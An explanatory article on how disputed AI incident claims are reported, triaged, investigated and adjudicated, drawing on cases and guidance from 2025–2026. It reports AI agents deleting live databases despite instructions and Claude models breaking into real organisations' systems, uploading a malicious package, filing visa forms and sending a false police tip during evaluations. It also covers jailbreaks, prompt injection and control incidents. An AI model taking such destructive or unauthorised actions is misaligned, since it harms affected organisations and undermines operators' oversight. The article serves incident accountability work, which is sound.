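# Who should decide disputed claims that an AI incident or failure occurred

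## What a dispute over an AI incident is about

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused, or helped cause, harm, loss or a breach of policy. An incident may occur when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a programming tool wipes a company's files. The reporter, the person or organisation that makes the claim, is often a customer or an outside researcher who can see only part of the system. The developer, the company or group that built the system, usually sees more of it and has reasons to contest the claim. No single body has general authority over these disputes. Volunteer databases, security response teams, regulators, investigation boards and courts each handle some of them, using different evidence and powers.

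In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire edited season of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company, Mastiff, let it into the server that held the finished material. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, instead of only answering in text.) The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of any AI, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, although the article's headline stated as fact that an agent had deleted the season. The headline of Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) was phrased as a question. Within days TV4 had investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reported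 in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Nobody disputed that the season was gone, only what had caused the loss. The only finding came from TV4, which had postponed the premiere to 2027, and Priestley doesn't explain how TV4 reached it.

### What counts as an incident

Three related terms have different meanings. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when an agent sends a command to delete a database and the server rejects it. A flaw is model behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope, whether or not harm followed. An agent that ignores a "do not delete" instruction in one session out of fifty has a flaw even if nobody has lost a file. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to break its security, for instance by planting text on a web page that makes an agent reading the page reveal passwords.

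Published definitions differ from these and from each other. Writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an "incident" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* as actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and call a near miss a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and add that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer catalogue, also includes *alleged* harms and near-harms, even if they are unverified. This matters in a dispute because an entry in the database is not a claim that the event took place.

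The meaning of "flaw" also varies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form, applies the word to anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. Including implicit policies helps the reporter, because a developer that wrote little down would otherwise have few commitments to violate. The same table of terms begins its definitions of "hazard" and "vulnerability" with identical words, describing each as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It separates them mainly by who uses them, with safety engineers preferring "hazard" and security staff preferring "vulnerability", so a reporter may have two names for the same problem.

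The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, calls existing definitions "inconsistent and unclear". The participants disagreed over whether a definition should require proven damage or include warning signs. They also disagreed over whether to count deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as a fraudster's deepfake, and diffuse effects that don't come from a single event, such as job losses. A developer and a reporter who use different definitions can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an incident occurred.

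### Five questions in one invented case

Suppose a firm sells appointment software to dental clinics, and one of its engineers asks a coding agent to fix a login error in a test copy. The firm's instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of every session, forbids any command that deletes data unless an engineer approves it. The agent finds an access key in the project folder, uses it to connect to the firm's hosting company, and deletes the live database. Forty clinics lose six days of bookings. The firm announces that the agent disobeyed. The agent's developer replies that the firm had given the agent permission, because the key carried full administrator rights and somebody at the firm had switched off the prompt that asks a human to approve each command.

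Both statements may be true, since they answer different questions. A dispute of this kind can turn on any of five.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Log of deletion requests; state of the database before and after | Hosting company; customer |
| Did the AI system cause it? | Session record of prompts, outputs and commands, matched to the hosting log | Developer; sometimes a copy with the customer |
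| Was it a failure, or what the system was meant to do? | Instruction file and settings; the manual as it stood that day; repeat runs on the same model version | Customer for the file and settings; developer for the rest |
| Was the harm serious enough to count? | Lost records, hours of outage, missed treatment, cost of repair | Customer; clinics and patients |
| Who answers for it? | Contracts, default settings, record of who changed which permission | All of the companies, each in part |

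In the invented case, the hosting log quickly settles the first question. Real disputes can stall on it. In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Amazon publicly called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Yet according to the newspaper, the company had acknowledged a second incident and said only that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So an event did occur, and Amazon was disputing how it had been described. Anyone asked to rule on "the second outage" would first have to specify the exact claim.

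Cause is harder to establish, partly because an engineer could have used the same access key as the agent. The session record has to show the agent issuing the command at the moment the hosting company received it. The agent's later account of its actions is a poor substitute. When an agent made by the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, it answered questions by admitting to unauthorised commands and to "panicking" (Nolan, 2025). A model generates such a confession in reply to a prompt, and only the session record can show whether it is accurate.

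People can also disagree about what counts as a cause when two things had to go wrong. The undisputed Amazon outage, in December 2025, is close to the dental case. Four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and that the tool had opted to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made this mistake, but in this case no person did. That objection seems right, because the OECD wording requires only that an AI system lead to harm "directly or indirectly". The tool's action can therefore be a cause even if a careless permission was another. Amazon's argument is stronger on who should answer for the outage.

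The real disagreement between the firm and the developer is whether the deletion was a failure. The firm had given the agent permissions that let it delete the database, but had instructed it not to. If the developer promised in its manual that the agent follows the instruction file, the deletion falls outside the stated intent and is a flaw. If the developer warned there that the file is only guidance and that permission settings are the only hard limit, it has a respectable defence. Under the "implicit policy" test, the firm could still reply that nobody sells a tool meant to destroy live data during a login repair.

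Repeating the task would help here, but only on the same version of the model. Once the developer withdraws that version, outsiders cannot repeat the task. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Even if the developer wins on this question, the event may stay on the record, because Perset and Aranda include harm from misuse, intentional or not, and from uses outside a system's intended purpose.

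The developer usually knows the least about how serious an event was, because the losses fall on others. The two sides can also choose different measures without contradicting each other. Amazon described its December outage as "extremely limited" because it affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, while the *Financial Times* reported that it lasted 13 hours. Perset and Aranda would count the dental firm's loss as an incident, since they classify financial harm as harm to property. But they leave each jurisdiction to define a "serious" incident, and legal thresholds differ widely. The classification could change if even one patient missed urgent treatment because of a lost booking.

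The last question, who is responsible, can remain unsettled after the others are settled. A case from April 2026 involved four companies. PocketOS, a small software firm, was using the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had instructions against destructive commands. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes a post in which Crane wrote, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) He blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it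 was building safeguards.

According to The Future Society, disputes over where a harm began are hard to settle because developers know how the model behaves, deployers see what happens in use, and confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data. Each can then plausibly say that the harm began elsewhere. Evidence of who could have prevented the event is sometimes easier to get. In the Amazon case, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and no mandatory peer review, and AWS introduced peer review afterwards. Adding a safeguard later indicates who had the power to add it earlier, though it isn't an admission of fault.

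### Sorting, investigating and ruling

"Looking into" an incident can mean several different things. Triage is the first sorting of reports by plausibility, urgency and proper recipient. Someone who monitors the developer's inbox reads the dental firm's message and judges, perhaps in minutes, whether it deserves attention and who should handle it. In coordination, a third party passes reports between the sides and helps settle timing and publication. A coordinator might ask the hosting company for its log and persuade the firm to hold back the technical details until a repair is ready. Investigation means finding out what happened and why, with or without a ruling on blame. Adjudication is a decision on a contested claim by someone with recognised authority to make it. Liability is the legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for the harm, and it normally depends on a contract, a statute or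 a court.

People easily mistake one of these for another. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of news reports, is triage. It sounds like a ruling because it states that the event meets the criteria for an AI incident, but a label marks that reasoning as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. TV4 carried out an investigation, and its conclusion may well be correct, but neither *Aftonbladet* nor anyone else had agreed to accept it.

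A practical reason to give these jobs to different bodies is that people who fear a fine do not volunteer reports. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that systems rarely aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The engineer who switched off the approval prompt at the dental firm will speak more freely to an investigator who cannot penalise anyone, and without that account the investigator may never learn why the prompt was off.

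### Two ways to be wrong

An adjudicator can endorse a false claim or dismiss a true one. If TV4's finding is right, an incident database that recorded the Swedish deletion as established fact on the first day would have endorsed a false claim. Mastiff would have been blamed for letting an agent run unchecked, and the developer of any agent that the public linked to the story would have lost business. Other broadcasters would have restricted their AI tools when they needed to check their backups.

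Dismissing a true claim first hurts the reporter, who loses any chance of redress and perhaps some reputation. If the dental firm is right and the adjudicator sides with the developer, the flaw stays in the product and the next firm to use it loses its database too. That firm doesn't know the case affects it, so it won't write to the adjudicator, whereas a wrongly accused developer knows at once and has lawyers and a press office. An adjudicator that responds to complaints will therefore probably hear more about false claims being upheld than about true claims being dismissed, regardless of which error does more damage.

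How sure an adjudicator should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the claim is true. Let *F* be the cost of endorsing it if it is false, and *D* the cost of dismissing it if it is true. Endorsing carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and dismissing carries one of *p* × *D*. Endorsing is the cheaper course when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the bar is one half, which is the "more likely than not" standard familiar from civil courts. But the harm from each mistake depends on what the decision does. A notice advising other customers to check their agent's permissions takes them an hour if the claim is false and may save a database if it is true. If *D* is nine times *F*, the bar falls to one in ten. For an order that the developer compensate forty clinics, the bar stays near one half, because a mistake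 either way leaves somebody wrongly out of pocket by about the same sum. An adjudicator who put the probability of the dental firm's claim at 40 per cent would therefore be right to issue the notice but refuse the order.

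## How incident reports are received and sorted

Triaging a complaint like the dental firm's takes six steps: intake, a check for missing information, removal of duplicates, a first test of plausibility, a severity rating, and routing to whoever should act. Teams vary the order and often combine several steps. A claim can drop out at any step, but only the people who test plausibility or rate severity assess its merits.

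### Where a report can drop out

People who want to report an AI incident may have nowhere to send the claim. Outsiders often have no way to tell a developer about a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers haven't heard of the channels that do exist. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which matters to an employee who wants to report an employer's AI agent.

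A recipient can also stop accepting reports. Curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and servers worldwide, took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because its maintainers needed a rest. One person emailed a report to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, anyway. "I just ignored that email," he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can issue entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CNA rules require a response within 72 hours in some critical cases. Stenberg said the body above curl in the CVE hierarchy could step in if necessary. That body never had to step in, but nobody had judged the emailed report.

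The check for missing information can stop a true report whose author doesn't know enough. Longpre and colleagues compared forms ranging from seven fields, for OpenAI's form on the reporting platform Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a project that collects attacks on AI systems. The dental firm knows which coding tool it bought, but perhaps not which model version the tool used. If the form requires a version and has no "unknown" option, the firm has to guess or give up, and if it gives up, the developer has no record of the attempt.

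Triagers then merge reports that look alike. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-copies with slightly different prompts could overwhelm a system, and they suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Looser matching also makes it easier to merge two different failures. "Agent deleted live database" describes both an agent that ignored its instruction file and one that never loaded the file. If a developer treats the two reports as one, fixes the loading error and closes both, it has accidentally dismissed the dental firm's claim. Repeat reports are also evidence of how often a model fails, so somebody should at least count them.

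Checking whether a report is plausible takes work. In May 2025 curl received what looked like a careful report of a weakness in its handling of the HTTP/3 protocol, with output from a debugger. The function in the report did not exist and the debugger session was fake, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk in which Stenberg admitted to wasting "far too much time" on the report. Anyone can search curl's public code for a function name. A claim about a closed AI model is harder to check, because a triager at the developer has to match the reporter's transcript against internal logs, which volunteers at incident databases don't have.

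How long to spend on a doubtful report depends on what it would cost to lose a true one. Let *c* be the cost of reading the report properly, *p* the probability that it is true and *D*, as before, the cost of dismissing a true claim. If a proper reading reliably reveals the truth, it is worth doing when

*p* × *D* > *c*.

If a report has a 4 per cent chance of being true, it is worth an hour's reading when wrongly dismissing it would take more than 25 hours of somebody's time. A deleted database easily takes that much. But a team with forty such reports and one free day will still skip most of them.

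Severity ratings can also keep a true claim from being counted. Curl's maintainers label a new report as awaiting assessment and then rate it. A rating of "none" covers reports with no security risk and those whose risk falls below the bar for "low". The maintainers raised that bar in autumn 2026, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, so the same accurate report could have counted as a vulnerability in April and as an ordinary bug in November. Since 26 October, they have handled all but the most serious reports in public, and they will reassess a rating if someone makes a convincing objection.

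Routing has become harder as reports multiply. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, held an online forum in July 2026 on vulnerabilities found with AI. Deana O'Meara of the chip company NVIDIA said it can be hard to identify the right engineering team for a finding. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described findings in abandoned projects that nobody is clearly responsible for. The dental firm could write to the agent's developer or to the hosting company, and each could reply in good faith that the other is responsible.

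### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form to reduce these losses. They compared the 12 systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and identified five design problems. Reporters struggle to find the right channel or learn what will happen to a report. Recipients accept different kinds of problem and classify them differently. Their forms omit details that triagers need. For example, only two ask whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, which recipients called critical for setting priorities. Recipients seldom pass reports on, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to file five reports. Few systems offer guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

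A reporter using FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal submission and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which further questions appear. Six answers are required, and the longest path has about 30 questions. The reporter can then download the finished file and keep it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. If the reporter has named a model, the software adds its developer to the suggested recipients.

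The site was running as a demonstration when the MIT AI Risk Initiative described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Security researchers tested early versions with flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave for later work whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up triage.

They also leave open what happens when recipients disagree. Suppose the developer closes the dental firm's report as a customer's mistake, an incident database publishes it, and a security coordinator declines it because nobody broke into anything. FLARE-AI's technical design lets recipients send status updates back, so the firm could learn of all three decisions, but it has no step for reconciling them. A recipient can repair the flaw or coordinate a repair among the affected companies, as Carnegie Mellon University's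 *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains, but neither action decides whose account is correct. FLARE-AI also has no counterpart to the independent panel that mediated disputes at a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The common form does give everyone the same text, so the parties are at least disagreeing about the same claim.

### Scope rules as rulings in advance

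A developer that publishes a scope rule decides in advance which events its triagers will consider. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI vulnerability programme defines four categories of prompt attack (text written to make a model misbehave) and accepts three. Google sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. OpenAI takes vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd and policy-breaking outputs through another form, and the same problem may fit more than one option. Anthropic's public form is for vulnerabilities, while its reward programme for safety failures was invitation-only. Longpre and colleagues examined these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and companies can change their rules.

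Companies have good reasons for the limits. A company that pays for findings has to say what it will pay for, and a security engineer may know little about problems such as racial bias in a hiring model. Sending a report elsewhere does no harm if somebody reads it there. But if the reporter hears nothing after "out of scope", they can't tell whether the claim was false, true but harmless, or true and serious but another team's job.

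The dental firm could easily get this answer. Its agent used a working key, so no one breached the firm's security, and a programme that handles only vulnerabilities would close the report without looking at the instruction file. The developer could then accurately say that its security programme had found no vulnerability. A journalist or judge might take this as evidence that the agent had worked properly, although nobody had checked.

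Publishing closed reports would let outsiders catch such cases. Curl's maintainers want to make every submission public once they have dealt with it, including the incorrect ones, with each clearly labeled as correct or incorrect. They briefly moved their intake to the code-hosting site GitHub, and one of their complaints was that they couldn't publish invalid reports there (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). AI developers would need to remove private data and dangerous instructions from reports first, but they could publish the number of reports they exclude under each scope rule without revealing anything sensitive.

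### The flood of AI-generated reports

The best figures on volume are for software vulnerabilities rather than AI incidents, but the same companies take in both kinds of report. Bugcrowd handles reports for OpenAI, and its competitor HackerOne handles them for Anthropic. Curl's numbers show two separate changes, and come from Brockmeier's account of the talk, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and later posts by Stenberg, including *ignore the slop*.

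| Period | Reports to curl | Share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Baseline | About one in six |
| 2025 and early 2026 | More than double earlier years | One in 20 or 30 |
| Spring 2026 | Double the 2025 rate; more than one a day by May | 15 to 16 per cent |
| November 2026, one batch from an Anthropic scanning service | 45 | 11 per cent |

During 2025 the extra reports were mostly worthless. In one week of December, curl received 12 reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2025. Curl had been paying between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed vulnerability, and it stopped paying at the end of January 2026. From March the reports were far more accurate, and there were more of them than ever, so the maintainers' main work shifted from identifying fabricated reports to handling real ones.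 Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

The number of reports Bugcrowd received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most proved false, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. Bugcrowd's clients pay rewards and curl no longer did, which may explain some of the difference between their experiences that spring. Another possible explanation, suggested by the CVE Program's notes, is that teams with stronger filters or more mature intake get better reports than those with open channels.

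More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE forum, and about half of those polled there worked on receiving and validating reports. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many complained of duplicates and of long, professional-looking reports that were still wrong, and the organisers identified triage as the main bottleneck. A smaller group had noticed no meaningful change. The organisers called the poll a trial run, and people with a backlog were probably keener to attend, so the responses are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

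### Whom the filters shut out

Stenberg said that every way of limiting reports also makes honest reporting harder. He had tried several. When curl required reporters to declare their use of AI, three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. By autumn 2026 every report to curl involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI-generated reports would have excluded them all, including one about a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with the company's scanner and that curl fixed in October. It was only the third flaw that curl had rated "high" since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has also warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

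Reputation scores favour people who report often, such as professional bug hunters. Curl's maintainers would like to consider how reporters have behaved towards other projects and to limit how often new accounts can submit. The dental firm is filing its first report, so it would start at the bottom of the queue. A good record is also an imperfect guide to the next report. The scanner that found October's serious flaw also produced the November batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which 40 were not vulnerabilities, although 36 of those 40 were real bugs.

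Deposits deter people with little money more than people with bad claims. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each one that proves real. A reporter would expect to gain only if the chance of acceptance were above one half. At curl's 2026 confirmation rate of about 15 per cent, the average reporter would lose $7 per report, even though curl considers most of these reports useful. Anthropic could have submitted its batch of 45 for a net cost of $350, which would not have deterred it. A student might hesitate over $10, and a whistleblower would have to make a traceable payment. A developer that kept the forfeited deposits would also profit from rejecting claims.

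Requiring the reporter to reproduce the problem works better for ordinary software than for AI. For ordinary software, AI tools now make a working demonstration easy to produce, so the requirement excludes few honest reporters, and a maintainer can check the demonstration by running it. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a real failure may not recur on a retest. The agent discussed earlier, for example, disobeys in one session out of fifty. If sessions are independent, a triager who runs the task *n* times has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ of seeing the failure at least once. Ten runs give an 18 per cent chance, and it takes about 150 to reach 95 per cent. A triager who stops at ten runs and closes any report they could not reproduce will therefore wrongly close about four in five true reports of this flaw.

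Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This is reasonable to ask of a researcher with the budget to run repeated tests, but a customer who has lost a database once cannot supply a rate and should not have to risk another database to measure one. For a single past event, it is fairer to ask for the session record and the hosting log than to ask the customer to reproduce the failure.

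Automated screening works best for narrow checks. At the CVE forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool in development that tests whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It also checks the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a person to review. Such a check would have exposed the HTTP/3 report in seconds. At the same event, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misclassify findings, fail without clear warning, or be manipulated by the person submitting the report. Models rate severity more usefully when they assess each criterion separately than when they produce a single score.

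For AI incidents, an existence check would also flag reports from honest customers who give the wrong model version. Sending such a report back with a question would be safer than rejecting it. A team can find out how many true claims its screening wrongly rejects only by having someone read a fairly large random sample of the rejects. If a reviewer reads 50 rejected reports and finds no true ones, as many as 6 per cent of all the rejects could still be true at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or nearly 60 in a thousand.

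## How the facts of an incident are established

After a claim passes triage, someone still has to find out what happened. In the hypothetical dental case, an investigator would have to trace the missing database to the command that deleted it, then find out what led the agent to issue that command. The customer and the hosting company hold the records needed for the first step, and the developer usually holds those needed for the second.

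### Matching one record against another

The investigator would start with the hosting company's log, which gives the time of the deletion request and the access key used to make it. The investigator would then check the tool-call log, which lists every command the agent sent to other software and every reply it got. If a command in that log has the same request number as the deletion, the agent sent the deletion request. If none does, a person or another program probably used the key. The investigator can trace a matching command back through the session to the model output that produced it, and can read the engineer's request, the instruction file, and any other files or web pages the model had received by then.

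Ordinary logs often lack that text. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reviewers may be unable to tell what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under, even when all the logging worked. Darinor recommends recording this information in the harness, the program that assembles the model's input and runs its commands, and storing it where the agent can't rewrite it. The reason for the model's choice remains the hardest to recover. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately address.

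The question of authority depends on settings, which tend to change soon after an incident because engineers should cancel the key first. The dental developer's defence depends on proof of what rights the key carried that day and who had switched off the approval prompt. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises firms to catalogue their systems' roles and keys before an incident occurs.

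Records kept by the people who suffered the harm are hard for a developer to dismiss, but they rarely show the cause. The clinics can prove that six days of bookings disappeared, but not what removed them.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence than a confession in reply to a later question, because the model generated it before anyone was asking about blame. But it may leave out things that influenced the action, and the developer and the victim can each quote the parts that help their case. SecurityWeek reported that a Claude model broke into a real company's systems during a test. The model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87 per cent of its recorded reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in 1 per cent.

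### Why a rerun may prove little

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a clean rerun is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a triager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent has a flaw that appears in one run in fifty, and ten test runs go well. A flawed agent would pass all ten 82 per cent of the time and a sound one always would, so the triager should still put the chance of a flaw at 0.82 / (0.82 + 1), or 45 per cent. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because providers process many customers' requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences. These can change a word early in a session, which can then change the rest of the session.

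A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users. Anyone who tried in May to reproduce an answer from that week was testing a different model under the same name. Some developers sell dated versions that stay fixed, so investigators can retest an answer from one of these until the developer retires it.

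The model is also only one part of the product. The developer's standing instructions, its safety filters, the search tool and any memory of earlier sessions can all affect the result, and customers seldom see them. In May, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a talk abstract that recommends having prompt logs and baselines for model drift in place before an incident. With a baseline, the dental firm could at least tell whether its agent's behaviour had changed since the incident.

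A developer can run a more informative test by restarting a saved session just before the harmful action and changing one thing at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using this method, along with direct inspection of internal states, to study break-ins by Anthropic's own models. The dental firm's developer could run the last stretch of the session 200 times with the instruction file and 200 times without it. If the agent deleted the database about equally often in both sets, the file had little effect, regardless of the manual's claims. This test would measure the agent's tendencies, but only the original session record can establish what it did during the incident.

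That record may not last long. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep business customers' data for 30 days, and it keeps nothing for customers with a zero-retention contract. Such a contract protects privacy but can leave the developer unable to prove its defence. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns in a guidebook that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. It advises firms to prepare procedures for reproducing incidents and instructions for chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and when. The dental firm should ask the developer and the hosting company to preserve their logs on the first day, before anyone has agreed on what went wrong.

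### The American guidance of October 2026

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, and it calls such systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An occurrence can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

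An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. In a footnote, the agencies give two examples of instructed actions: those that result from a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants for the model to read, and those of a model that someone has deliberately backdoored. The agencies do not count an event as a control incident if either was its primary cause. If the dental agent had deleted the database because of a hidden order on a web page, the clinics would have lost the same bookings, but the event would no longer be a control incident. In May, NIST had proposed a similar division between attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction.

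The exclusion is reasonable because the two kinds of event need different fixes. But it also gives a developer a reason to look for an attacker, and nobody can check a claim that an attacker was responsible without a record of everything the model read before it acted. The word "significant" may cause as many disputes. The agencies say that severity depends on factors such as the actions taken and their impact, and they leave a scoring system to future work.

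Under the practices, organisations should secure and validate their monitoring tools, and collect, retain and analyse evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists the detailed demands, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A root-cause analysis continues past the first mistake. In the dental case, investigators would ask why an administrator's key was in the project folder, and then why a session with the approval prompt switched off could reach live systems.

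Hoefer points out that such a candid report would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep it short, and they can do so if reporting is voluntary. The agencies' work on the subject is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

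### Events that only the developer noticed

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

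Anthropic also missed an incident in its search. It had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, and a fourth break-in in it, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the record before the reviewer read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further case as severe.

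A month later the company disclosed milder events, including cases in which its models submitted forms on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their impact as minimal and does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Hoefer recounts one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

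In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police record confirmed Anthropic's account, leaving little to dispute except the delay, which the police called "unacceptable".

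| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic could not reach at first | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

For most of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, Anthropic had not yet found the tip. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. Faster monitoring would have found the tip sooner. The further delay of a week or two before the police heard was a choice, and an adjudicator should judge it separately.

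It is less clear whether the tip was a control incident. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The ban on destructive submissions is better read as implicitly covering invented evidence in a murder case, though a developer could argue that the model had followed its instructions. It is also debatable whether a message that ended up as spam was "significant".

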